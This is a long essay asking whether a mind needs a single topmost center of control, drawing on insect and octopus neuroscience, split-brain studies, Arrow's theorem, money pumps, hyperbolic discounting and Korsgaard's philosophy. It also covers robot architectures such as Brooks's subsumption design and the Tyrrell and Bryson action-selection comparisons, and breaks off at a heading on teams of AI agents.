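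For most parts of the fly's body, the strongest influence on the neurons that drive muscles and organs comes from sensors in the same part. Sensors in the throat, for example, mainly influence the neurons that move the throat, and its movements affect the sensors. Longer pathways connect these local loops. A sensor in the crop, where the fly stores food, could limit swallowing when the crop is filling too fast. Many of the long-distance neurons fall into groups that Bates and colleagues could match with a behavior, such as walking, feeding or escaping, and these groups influence one another. One circuit seems able to stiffen all the legs and suppress walking when something touches the fly. If it works as the wiring suggests, it resolves the conflict between standing firm and walking on without involving a higher center.

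The central complex, which handles navigation, and the mushroom body, which handles learning about smells, looked different. Neither had much influence on the neurons that drive the body, and their outputs strongly reached only a few of the long-distance neurons, several of them involved in steering. Bates and colleagues conclude that these regions supervise some behaviors but not all. For instance, a smell the fly has learned to associate with safety may suppress backing away from a threat. This resembles the occasional supervisor in Norman and Shallice's model, except that each region has its own specialty.

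However, low influence on the muscles is weaker evidence against a topmost center than it seems, because the score falls with distance and we would expect such a center to work through intermediaries. A chief executive five levels above the factory floor would also score badly. The better evidence is that the two regions reach so few of the long-distance neurons, and that disrupting these regions has limited and specific effects on behavior.

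Inferring function from wiring has other limits. The influence score doesn't show whether one neuron excites another or silences it, a difference that matters greatly in a conflict. Only 18% of the connections on the map have an identified neuron at both ends. Bates and colleagues say that the scores are "no substitute for experiments". Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, for example, but when Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time in 2023, the signals often spread differently from what the diagram predicted. This was partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to.

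### From flies and mice to people

The findings about local feedback loops probably generalize best. Vertebrates have these loops in the spinal cord and brainstem, and Sherrington's dogs could still settle conflicts over control of a leg without the brain. The mouse results about expectation may well generalize to people, because mice and people share the same main brain structures, but nobody can check this by recording from single cells across a whole human brain.

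Inferring from these animal experiments which brain areas people could do without is much riskier. A stroke in the motor cortex often leaves a person partly paralyzed, while similar damage affects a rat's walking far less. So evidence about whether humans need their frontal lobes for control has to come mainly from humans. The animals also had no plans to compare, as a person does after accepting two invitations for the same day.

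Flies may not be a clear case of an animal without an executive. Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025), in *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, argue that some insects suppress strong impulses in a way that resembles human self-control. When researchers put crickets on a hot floor with one cool spot, the crickets at first stayed near the walls, as frightened crickets do, but learned to cross open ground to reach the spot. Baran and colleagues warn that a specialized routine could produce the same behavior. A fly without a topmost center would count against only the claim that every possible mind must have one, and only if flies have minds.

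### Octopus arms

The octopus is a popular example of an animal with no topmost center of control. About two thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and his colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and then stimulated the arm. It extended almost as it does in an intact octopus, with a bend traveling from the base toward the tip. The program for reaching must therefore be in the arm, and the brain may only have to start and aim it.

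An octopus's arms also have a local way to avoid tangling with one another. Their suckers grip almost anything they touch, but in 2014, Nir Nesher and his colleagues found that freshly amputated arms did not grip octopus skin, apparently because a chemical in the skin prevents it. Whole octopuses did sometimes grip an amputated arm, which suggests that the brain can override this local control.

A 2011 experiment gives more direct evidence that the brain guides the arms. Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to get food with a single arm. The arm had to leave the water, so it couldn't find the food by taste, and the octopus could identify the right compartment only by sight. The octopuses learned to direct the arm there. In 2020, members of the same group showed that octopuses can also learn such a task from what the arm feels, so the brain also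 receives and uses information from the arms.

The octopus's arms work out the details of movements, and the brain can still direct them. None of these experiments shows an arm overruling the brain. The results fit a center that delegates a great deal at least as well as they fit control with no top. They are better evidence against a center that manages every detail than against having a topmost center at all.

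### People with divided hemispheres

The closest thing to divided control in humans results from an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry studied such patients at Caltech, and this work earned him a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024, *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*).

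Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere also produces speech. In an example from *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), "hot" appears to a patient's left and "dog" to the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but the left hand draws a fire. The patient doesn't combine the words into "hot dog" because neither hemisphere receives both.

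Bekir and colleagues tested four patients. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in three of them and left about a centimeter at the very back in the fourth, BT. The tests included counting fingers at the edge of vision, feeling a touch on one hand and showing the matching place on the other, naming an object by touch, and making gestures on spoken command. Most tests had one version that a single hemisphere could do and another that needed both. A patient who passed the first but scored at chance on the second had a disconnection between the hemispheres.

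The three fully divided patients showed disconnections. BT showed none on any task, although he was expected to combine information only for vision because his remaining fibers mainly connect visual areas. He had the operation at 22 and took the tests about six or seven years later, so his brain had had time to reorganize, and one patient is too few to tell how common this outcome is. Still, a centimeter of fibers seems to have been enough to keep his behavior unified.

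All four patients still had a brainstem that served both hemispheres, but only BT could combine what the two hemispheres received. The obvious difference is that BT's hemispheres were still directly connected by a bundle of fibers, which carries information between them but doesn't decide anything. So for these tasks, the unity we might have credited to a higher center may come from communication between equal hemispheres.

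In 2017, Yair Pinto and his colleagues reported less clear-cut findings from two split-brain patients. The patients could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where an object had appeared in any part of their view, but they could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto and his colleagues took this to mean that the surgery had divided perception but left a single conscious agent. The failures of the fully split patients studied by Bekir and colleagues make it harder to treat Pinto's two patients as typical. Patients differ in age, time since surgery and remaining connections, and any of these could affect the results.

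### Whether divided control means two minds

*Hemispheric disparity theory* sets out the puzzle as three statements that can't all be true: each person has one mind, which comes from one integrated brain; dividing the hemispheres produces two separate conscious experiences; and the patients report a largely unified experience.

Sperry thought that split-brain patients have two minds. Each hemisphere can perceive something, understand it and act on it while the other has no access to its reasons. If two people behaved like that, we would count two minds. The patient's report of being one person is weak evidence against there being two minds, because the report usually comes from the hemisphere that speaks. In the first weeks after surgery, some patients also have one hand undo what the other is doing, for example by unbuttoning a shirt as the other hand buttons it.

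The other answer is that a patient has one mind with poor internal communication. Outside the laboratory, these people usually walk, talk and run their lives like anyone else, and it takes special equipment or a blindfold to expose the division. The two hemispheres share a body, a brainstem and a lifetime of memories, and moving the eyes soon gives both of them the same scene. The philosopher Tim Bayne has suggested that consciousness may switch between the hemispheres, with only one stream at any moment. *How to Live in the Moment* notes that researchers also disagree about whether experience itself is divided or only the use of information in speech and reasoning. Birds have no corpus callosum, and some researchers have treated them as natural split-brain cases, though *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* calls the comparison overstated.

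Whether these patients are evidence against a topmost center depends on which answer is right. If a patient has one mind, neither hemisphere is its topmost center, because neither can resolve a conflict that it has no information about. That mind would then have no topmost center, unless some part of the shared brainstem can overrule both hemispheres. If the patient has two minds, each could have its own topmost center, and the operation would not be evidence against one. We can't use patients to test whether every mind has one topmost center if we count minds by counting centers of control, because that would make the claim true by definition.

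## Whether consistent choice and lasting plans need a single ruler

One argument for a topmost center of control is based on the need for consistent choices. Any mind, whatever it is made of, has to choose among options, and it does worse if its choices are inconsistent. If only a single ruler could make the choices of many parts consistent, every capable mind would need one. This argument doesn't depend on anatomy or on how many minds a split-brain patient has.

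### Three drives and a money pump

Suppose a woman can spend the evening at home with a new novel (A), at dinner with old friends (B), or at a concert with people she hardly knows (C). Three drives bear on the choice, and each pushes harder toward some options than others:

- rest: A, then B, then C
- company: B, then C, then A
- novelty: C, then A, then B

If she follows the majority of her drives, she prefers A to B, because rest and novelty favor A. She prefers B to C, because rest and company favor B. But she prefers C to A, because company and novelty favor C. Each drive's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits this discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

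Suppose she is planning to stay home with the novel and would pay a dollar to swap her plan for one she prefers. She pays a dollar to switch to the concert, another to switch from the concert to the dinner, and a third to switch from the dinner back to the novel. She now has the plan she started with and has lost three dollars. Philosophers call this a money pump.

She would probably notice before going round a second time, and three dollars is a small loss. But if she stops because she remembers paying, she is no longer simply following the majority. Going round only once doesn't help much either, because the result then depends on the order of the comparisons. If she compares A with B first and the winner with C, she goes to the concert. If she starts with B and C, she stays home. The option left out of the first comparison always wins, so a part that controlled the order would decide how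 she spends the evening.

If every combination of strict rankings were equally likely, three drives ranking three options would produce a circle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. The share rises with more drives or more options. Real conflicts may produce circles more often than random rankings do. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was the most intelligent but plain, another was the best looking but poor, and the third was rich but the least intelligent. May had arranged the three qualities in the same pattern as the drives above, and 17 of the students chose in a circle.

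### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority rule is just a bad method. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any method would do better. He was thinking of societies, but his conditions also make sense for drives. A method for turning several rankings into one should, he thought, do the following:

1. It should work for any combination of rankings.
2. It should always produce a consistent ranking of all the options, possibly with ties.
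3. If every drive prefers one option to another, the overall ranking should too.
4. How two options compare overall should depend only on how each drive ranks those two.
5. No drive should be a dictator, meaning one whose every strict preference becomes the overall preference, whatever the other drives prefer.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. A method that meets the first four has a dictator.

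One proof also relies on Condorcet's circle. A group of drives is decisive if the overall ranking always follows the group when its members agree. By the third condition, all the drives together are decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more drives contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step leaves a single decisive drive.

Suppose rest and company are decisive together, and the three drives have the rankings given above. Rest and company both prefer B to C, so B must rank above C overall. If A also ranks above C, rest has won that pair against both other drives. If A doesn't rank above C, then B must rank above A, and company has won that pair against both others. Either way, one drive has won a pair alone, and by the fourth condition it would win that pair however the drives ranked the remaining option. A further step shows that a drive that can win one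 pair alone in this way can win every pair.

A dictator in Arrow's sense is not a topmost center of control. So even if a capable mind needs consistent preferences and only a dictator can guarantee them, it doesn't follow that the mind needs such a center.

### Agreeing with the result and controlling it

Arrow's definition of a dictator requires only that the overall ranking match one member's preferences, whether or not that member controls the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a man who has no preferences of his own and copies whoever is nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and the person beside him always form a majority, so Zelig counts as a dictator though he controls nothing. A mind could contain something similar, such as a part that describes the person's choices and approves of whatever has already won.

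Zelig never stands alone, so his case depends on a limited range of preferences. Under Arrow's first condition, a dictator must sometimes prevail against everyone else, which looks more like power. But the dictator could still be a simple drive. If hunger always prevailed over every other drive, the mind would satisfy Arrow's first four conditions without an executive.

An executive that bases its ranking on the drives' rankings doesn't escape the theorem either, because Arrow's conditions apply to its method of combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes this point about a single decision maker who combines several criteria. The executive could instead ignore the drives and follow its own preferences, but then someone would have to explain where those preferences came from and why they were consistent. The woman would also stay home even on evenings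 when all three drives favored dinner.

Consistent choices show that a mind acts as if from a single ranking of options, but not that any part of it contains or imposes that ranking. In *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, for example, Bechtel and Huang describe how each of a leech's ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells along its body, decides for itself whether to walk or swim. The ganglia influence one another until they agree, and the leech does one or the other.

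A single ruler would not guarantee consistent choices either, because a ruler whose own preferences ran in a circle could lose money in the same way as the woman.

### Using strengths and limiting conflicts

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Adding the strengths of drives within one mind is more plausible, and it removes the circle of preferences.

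Suppose the strengths are these:

| Drive | Novel (A) | Dinner (B) | Concert (C) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rest | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Company | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Novelty | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 12 |

The rankings haven't changed, but the totals put A above B and B above C. Because the totals are numbers, they can't also put C above A. A selector could compute the totals without any information about novels or concerts.

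The difficulty is that the choice depends on the unit used to measure each drive. If company's numbers were twice as large, the totals would be 15, 19 and 16, and she would go to dinner. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical strengths don't avoid Arrow's result if there is no way to compare one member's numbers with another's. The drives therefore need a common scale, like the one in Redgrave and colleagues' account of the basal ganglia. Evolution and learning could have set this scale without putting any part of the mind in charge of it.

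Another reply is that some conflicts never produce circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm best, then hot, then cold. The options lie along a line, and each bear likes them less the farther they are from its favorite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters with preferences like these always reach a consistent majority ranking, and that the middle voter's favorite wins, so the bears eat warm porridge. Baby has influence here because of its position in the middle, which another bear could hold in the next decision.

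Many everyday conflicts probably have this shape. For example, choosing how late to stay at a party involves only one quantity, and rest, company and hunger may each favor a different hour. But a novel, a dinner and a concert differ in several qualities at once. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no way of lining up A, B and C gives the three circular rankings this shape.

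### McCulloch's circular values

McCulloch questioned whether values have to form a ranking. In his 1945 paper, a value is a loop of nerve activity that carries out some purpose, and an animal prefers one act to another when the loop for the first inhibits the loop for the second. If each loop inhibits all the loops below it, the network can be drawn on flat paper without any lines crossing, and the animal's values form a hierarchy with one supreme end.

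But the loops can also inhibit one another in a circle, with A inhibiting B, B inhibiting C, and C inhibiting A. This network needs only six neurons. It can't be drawn on a flat page without lines crossing, but it can be on the surface of a doughnut. McCulloch saw the resulting circular preferences as consistency of a higher order, because the animal makes the same choice every time it meets the same pair. He concluded that values have no common scale, and that no theory based on such a scale could predict the animal's choices.

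He proved that a nervous system can have circular values, so no law of biology gives every mind a supreme end. But he was too quick to claim that a single circular preference rules out a common scale. May's students might have had a common scale but paid attention to different qualities in different pairs. If they focused on looks in one comparison and money in the next, that shift in attention could produce a circular preference.

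McCulloch's kind of consistency also doesn't protect an animal from the money pump, which works because the animal's choices are reliable. It is unclear what the animal would do if all three options appeared at once. If each loop is either on or off, activity in A silences B, which frees C, which silences A, and the network never settles. An animal that rarely met all three together might never suffer from this, so evolution could have left such a circle in place.

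### Judgments that don't add up

A mind also needs consistent beliefs, and pooling beliefs can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant had a duty not to do something, whether he did it, and whether he is liable, which requires both. The first judge answers yes to all three. The second denies only the duty, and the third denies only the act, so both find him not liable. Majorities accept the duty and the act but reject liability, so the court's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent.

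List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that the problem is general. They considered methods that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, count every member equally, and treat every proposition the same way. When the propositions are connected as in the court's case, no such method can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments.

Groups can still be consistent without a ruler if they stop treating every proposition in the same way. The court could vote only on the duty and the act, and derive its verdict from those votes. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. It could also settle the questions in sequence and let earlier answers constrain later ones. But if it voted on the duty and liability first, it would have to conclude that he didn't commit the act, although two judges think he did.

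A group that reasons from its votes on separate conditions can even reach a decision that every member opposes. Three partners in a bakery will open a second shop only if there is enough demand, they can borrow the money, and they can find staff. Each partner doubts a different condition. Each condition therefore gets two votes out of three, and the group opens the shop, though every partner thinks this is a mistake. Members can also misreport their views on a condition to get the conclusion they want.

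If the parts of a mind pooled their judgments like this, the person would be consistent but could hold a belief that none of the parts supported, which would be odd. Pettit has argued that a group that disciplines itself this way becomes an agent in its own right, with judgments that can't be found by simply counting its members' opinions. No member rules the group. The procedure makes it consistent, but somebody or something has to make sure the group follows the procedure.

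### Parts with vetoes

Arrow also required a complete ranking, in which any two options are either equally good or one is better. People don't always have one. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against a career in music. If the two were equally good, an extra $100 a year in law should make law the better choice. Usually the person still can't rank them, which is why philosophers such as Joseph Raz have argued that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either.

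Someone who leaves options unranked can lose money. Suppose a woman ranks neither a law career nor a music career above the other, even when law pays an extra $100 a year. If she swaps freely between unranked options, she might trade law with the extra $100 for music, and then trade music for law without it. She would have lost $100 a year and gained nothing. She can avoid this by refusing to swap unless the new option is better than the one she has.

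In 2019, the AI researcher John Wentworth pointed out that a committee behaves this way if every member has a veto. In one of his examples, a committee of two is choosing a pizza. The first member cares only about having pepperoni, and the second cares only about having mushrooms. Both would trade plain cheese for either topping, and one topping for a pizza with both. But the first vetoes trading pepperoni for mushrooms, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. It never pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, but no single ranking describes its choices.

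Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they don't go in circles. He suggested that this might explain why people often seem to consist of several parts with different wants. But his argument is about behavior, and a mind could behave like a committee without containing one.

If each of the three drives has a veto, the money pump stops, because every swap between the novel, the dinner and the concert makes at least one drive worse off. But the woman then keeps whichever plan she had first, even if two drives strongly favor another. In a related result from 1969, Allan Gibbard showed that if a method satisfies Arrow's other conditions but allows ties to be inconsistent, there must be some group whose members prevail when they agree and who each have a veto. That group can be as small as a single dictator or include every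 part of the mind.

### Deals between the parts

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that parts with vetoes have a reason to make deals, and that the deals push them toward a single ranking. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, another AI researcher.

John and David have to share a pizza. Their values for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | John | David |
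|---|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

These vetoes can leave them both worse off. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy. In the other, they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. With vetoes, they never switch, so John's average is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David's is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If they both give up these vetoes beforehand, they always switch, and John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. They still eat anchovy half the time, but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half.

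The deal can fail if one situation is more common. If they start with anchovy three times out of four, the deal lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When the two sign the deal, they draw lots, and David has only a one in three chance of giving up his veto. They still expect anchovy three quarters of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter. Both gain 0.25 on average.

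The general claim applies to any system that prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. For example, a person might prefer a slightly better paid law career to the same career at lower pay, but be unable to rank a music career against either. Such a system can do better by its own standards if it commits itself to filling these gaps in its preferences. Once no such gaps are left, a single ranking describes its choices.

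Wentworth and Lorell call the argument informal and list several weak points. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. It also has them look ahead when they sign the deal but consider only the present swap when they trade. That combination is strange in one mind, though less so if evolution produced the deal and the animal does the trading. Philosophers who defend unranked options reply that someone who plans ahead can reject every plan that is worse for all their parts without ranking every pair of options.

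The argument doesn't apply to parts of a mind that can't make binding deals, and Minsky thought the smallest agents couldn't. Even where the deal works, it doesn't create a ruler. John and David end up acting as if they followed a single ranking, but that ranking comes from their agreement, and neither has final authority.

### Bargaining with tomorrow

So far the conflicts have been between parts that exist at the same time. Plans add conflicts between a person now and the same person later. George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), traces many of these to the way people and animals discount rewards that are delayed. He argues that the value of a reward falls roughly as follows:

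V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the value the reward would have if it came immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, named after the shape of the curve.

Suppose a man can stay up late one night to watch a film, which is worth 60 to him when it starts, or go to bed and be rested a day later, which is worth 100 when it comes. He discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the delay in days. A day before bedtime, the film is worth 60/2 = 30 and being rested is worth 100/3, or about 33, so he plans to go to bed. At bedtime, the film is worth 60 and being rested is worth 100/2 = 50, so he watches the film. His preference reverses half a day before bedtime because the film is getting close, although he has learned nothing new.

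This wouldn't happen if each day of delay removed the same percentage of a reward's value. At 30% a day, being rested would be worth 70 at bedtime, against 60 for the film, and he would have preferred it all along. With hyperbolic discounting, he too can become a money pump, since he might pay a friend in the morning to take his laptop and pay again at night to get it back.

A topmost center of control wouldn't fix this by itself. If the center discounted the future hyperbolically, in the morning it would decide on an early night, at bedtime it would reverse that decision, and the other parts would follow it each time.

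One remedy is to remove the later choice. In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie gave pigeons a choice between a small amount of food at once and a larger amount after a wait. They nearly always took the small one. He then gave them a key they could peck before the choice, and its only effect was to prevent the small reward from becoming available. Only three of the ten pigeons learned to peck it, but apparently an animal doesn't need great intelligence to restrict its own later choices.

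People can also treat tonight's choice as a precedent. Suppose the man expects to do on later nights whatever he does tonight. At bedtime, he compares a series of films with a series of good nights' sleep. Over two nights, the films are worth 60 + 30 = 90 and the sleep about 83. Over three, the films are still worth more, at 110 to about 108. Over four, the sleep is worth more, at about 128 to 125. He now has a reason to go to bed without any part of him having to overpower the urge to watch.

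Ainslie compares this to bargaining between a series of selves, each of which will cooperate only if it expects the later ones to. Willpower is then the result of the bargain and not a separate faculty. His account also explains some familiar failures. A single lapse can ruin a resolution, because it destroys the expectation that the resolution will last. People look for exceptions, such as birthdays, that won't count as precedents. Someone who fears setting any bad precedent may become too rigid to enjoy a harmless evening off.

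The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that tonight's choice may only be evidence of what the man will do later. If going to bed tonight doesn't cause him to go to bed tomorrow, the later benefits give him no reason to go to bed tonight. Ainslie can answer that the choice does have an effect, because the man will remember it and expect more or less of himself. That seems right for people who keep track of their choices, but the effect must be large enough to last several nights.

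### Ideals that change slowly

Minsky is less confident that people can bargain with themselves. He observes that people promise themselves rewards for working, then break the promise, demand a larger reward, or hide the bargain's drawbacks. Such bargains may keep someone working for an afternoon, but learning a trade or raising a child takes years, and any plan that long will conflict with other interests.

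Minsky's example is someone who wants a large, expensive house. Buying it would mean saving for years and giving up other things. The person could try to become thriftier, but thinks, "that's just not the sort of person I am." Until something settles such doubts, the plan can collapse whenever the person changes their mind. He suggests that people commit themselves to their largest plans by using the agencies that change most slowly. These include the agencies that hold self-ideals, a person's standards for what they want to be. Children form many of these ideals early, by absorbing values from parents, friends and even the heroes of stories.

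An ideal can stabilize a plan simply by lasting longer than the urges to abandon it. Suppose a medical student wants to quit on 40 different evenings over six years. Each time, the urge fades within days, but her picture of herself as a doctor remains. Minsky adds that people simplify their ideas of themselves into traits and then train themselves to fit those traits, partly because they need to predict what they will do. If the student believes she always finishes things, she has a reason to finish medical school.

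Self-ideals last, which is one condition for a topmost center of control, but they don't clearly satisfy the others. Minsky says that ideals can conflict with one another, and that when a passing inclination clashes with an ideal, a person may change either one. Ideals are also too slow to settle quick conflicts, such as whether to brake or swerve. They guide the general course of a person's behavior over many years, but not how the person handles each situation.

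### Acting as one person

In a 1989 essay on personal identity, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that people have to regard themselves as single agents because each has one body to act with and one life to lead. Minsky also lists the single body among the practical reasons to think of a person as one thing, but he considers the idea of a single Self an obstacle to understanding how minds work. These positions are compatible, because a person deciding what to do may need to think as one agent even if a psychologist explaining the decision needs to describe many.

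In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard goes further and argues that without unity there is no action. She thinks that if a man's craving overpowers his other motives and his hand reaches for the bottle, something has happened in him, but he hasn't fully acted. For the movement to be his, it must come from him as a whole. She contrasts two models of the soul. In the combat model, reason and desire fight, and the stronger one determines what the person does. In the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato's *Republic*, the parts have different roles, like the offices of a city. Desire makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit carries out the decision.

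This seriously challenges the view that a selector is enough, because a selector is the combat model in its purest form. One could reply that Korsgaard's standard for action is too high. Many ordinary acts, like scratching an itch or reaching for a second biscuit, involve no decision by reason, yet we still hold people responsible for them. Korsgaard accepts that unity comes in degrees and that other animals also act, with instinct serving as their constitution. But if instinct can unify an animal, then not every creature that acts needs an executive to be unified.

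Korsgaard does hold that reason rules in people, but its authority comes from the constitution, just as a city's officials get theirs from its laws. Hart similarly argues that a king's power to make law depends on a rule of succession that people already accept. Korsgaard's view also allows for constitutions with no ruler. Suppose the woman with three drives adopts a rule that gives extra weight each evening to whichever drive lost the last time. Her evenings would follow a settled principle that takes account of all three drives, and none of them would rule. Korsgaard would say that the principle is the woman's own because she endorses it when she reflects. Reflecting on a principle takes something like an executive, but the executive could do it once and then leave the evenings to the rule.

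## What machines with and without central control have shown

Engineers can build one machine with a central planner and another without, and give both the same work. Nobody can rebuild a person without a central executive to make the same comparison. If a machine without a topmost center does a job, the job doesn't require one. Failure is weaker evidence that the job does require one, because someone may later build a better machine without a center.

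### Plan first, then act

Early robots had something close to an executive at the top. The best known was Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s to push large blocks around specially prepared rooms. The same basic design still dominated in the mid-1980s (Gat, 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*). In this design, a sensing system turned camera or sonar data into a model of the surroundings, a planning system used the model to decide what to do, and an execution system carried out the plan.

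The world can change while the robot is planning. If sensing and planning take ten seconds, a person walking at 1.5 meters per second can be 15 meters from their position in the model by the time the robot moves. The robot can start again with new data, but the new plan will be just as out of date. Shakey could manage because hardly anything else moved in its rooms.

### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, proposed dividing a robot by what it does, not by stages of processing. Each layer of his design adds one kind of behavior to a robot that already works without it. He called this a subsumption architecture, because higher layers can take over, or subsume, the roles of lower ones. The first three layers work like this:

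1. **Avoid.** Sonar measures the distance to nearby objects. The layer treats each object as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so a chair half a meter away pushes sixteen times as hard as one two meters away. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push. If something is directly ahead, the layer stops the motors.
2. **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random heading. It combines the heading with the pushes, so that the robot curves around obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the first layer's command.
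3. **Explore.** This layer picks out a distant place that looks reachable and sends a heading toward it, which replaces the random one.

A higher layer takes control by suppression, replacing a message on a wire in a lower layer with its own. The lower layer keeps running, so its messages get through again if the higher layer stops sending any. So if Explore breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering, whereas Shakey without its planner would have had nothing to carry out.

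Neither Explore nor the lowest layer is a topmost center of control, even though Explore is called "higher." Suppose Explore is steering the robot toward a door when someone steps in the way. The robot combines Explore's heading with the pushes and swerves. If the person is directly ahead, the lowest layer stops the motors whatever heading Explore sends. But the lowest layer has no influence on the destination while the way is clear. Brooks decided in advance which message would prevail at each junction, so no part of the robot has to decide it.

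Brooks later argued that such a robot only appears to an observer to have central control. It contains only competing layers that connect sensors to motors, though someone watching it steer around a person and reach the door would say that it had decided to go there. He thought Minsky's account of human behavior was similar. Brooks was better known for claiming that robots can do without internal representations of the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, finds as much representation in Brooks's robots as in traditional ones, and concludes that Brooks's robots differ in lacking central control.

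Brooks was right that his own robots had no central controller, as anyone can confirm by checking the wiring. The robots show that purposeful-looking behavior is poor evidence for a central controller. They don't show that people lack one, because nobody can check a person's wiring in the same way.

### Adding a planner without putting it in charge

In a 1991 reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that creatures can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but thought that a lack of concepts would limit them. Crossing a cluttered room may take only well-tuned perception, but playing chess or answering an unexpected question requires searching through possibilities that the senses don't present. Brooks's list of eight levels put exploring third and ended with planning changes to the world and reasoning about how objects behave. A robot with only the first three layers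 could not notice on Monday that two dinners on Friday clash.

Many robot designers then combined the two approaches. Their hybrids typically had a fast layer that reacted much as Brooks's did, a middle layer that started and stopped routines, and a planner that could run slowly because the robot didn't have to wait for it. The designs differed in how much authority the planner had. As Gat describes them, some planners produced plans for the middle layer to carry out, while others only responded to its queries. So Kirsh's objection shows that a capable machine needs a part that can plan, but that part doesn't have to be in charge.

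### Deciding early or late

In his 1993 doctoral thesis, Toby Tyrrell compared ways of choosing actions by testing them on the same simulated animal. The animal had to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, groom itself, sleep in its den, and mate. It usually misperceived anything that wasn't right next to it. Each method's score was the number of times the animal mated before it died.

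The best of Tyrrell's five methods kept every need active all the time. Each need sent weighted support down a network to particular movements, and only at the end did the program choose the movement with the most support. This allowed it to compromise between needs. Suppose hunger gives 5 points to going north and 4 to going northeast, while fear of a predator gives 5 to going east and 3 to going northeast. The program chooses northeast, with a total of 7, though neither need ranked it first.

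Joanna Bryson's program, the reactive hierarchy in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, decides early instead. At every step it goes down a list of drives in a fixed order and acts on the first one that the situation triggers. Fleeing comes before mating, and mating comes before finding food. The program ignores everything lower on the list until the next step, although a few drives switch off briefly after acting to give the others a turn. Bryson ran both programs in Tyrrell's four worlds, and then again with much less food. The average numbers of matings were:

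| World | Bryson | Tyrrell | Bryson, scarce food | Tyrrell, scarce food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Bryson knew the score she had to beat, and she chose her program's six most sensitive settings by trying random values in 4,400 trial lives. This could have affected the results with normal food, where the differences were small. With scarce food, her program did far better in three worlds but lost in the fourth. It was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's network.

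Both programs have a topmost center of control. Tyrrell's ends in a shared selector. Bryson's list of drives is very close to the table of rankings that could serve as a topmost center made of simple parts, because every conflict between drives goes to the same list, the result prevails, and a drive can win without having the strongest urge. So in most of these worlds, a crude center did better than one that took everything into account.

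In *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys sets out exact rules for a society like Minsky's. Its parts compete, and the winner is the one that expects to lose the most if another part wins. Suppose the part for eating expects a reward of 10 if it wins and 8 if the part for fleeing wins, so it has 2 to lose. The part for fleeing expects 5 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't, so it has 5 to lose and wins. The winner can act or call on any other part to act for it, including one too weak ever to win by itself.

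Humphrys insists that this isn't a hierarchy, because after the first step control can flow in any direction. But this also means that two parts may each learn that the other's action serves them better, and then call on each other forever. Humphrys suggests adding some randomness to the choice or forbidding chains of calls that loop back, a ban that would restore some of the one-way order of a hierarchy.

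### Teams of AI agents

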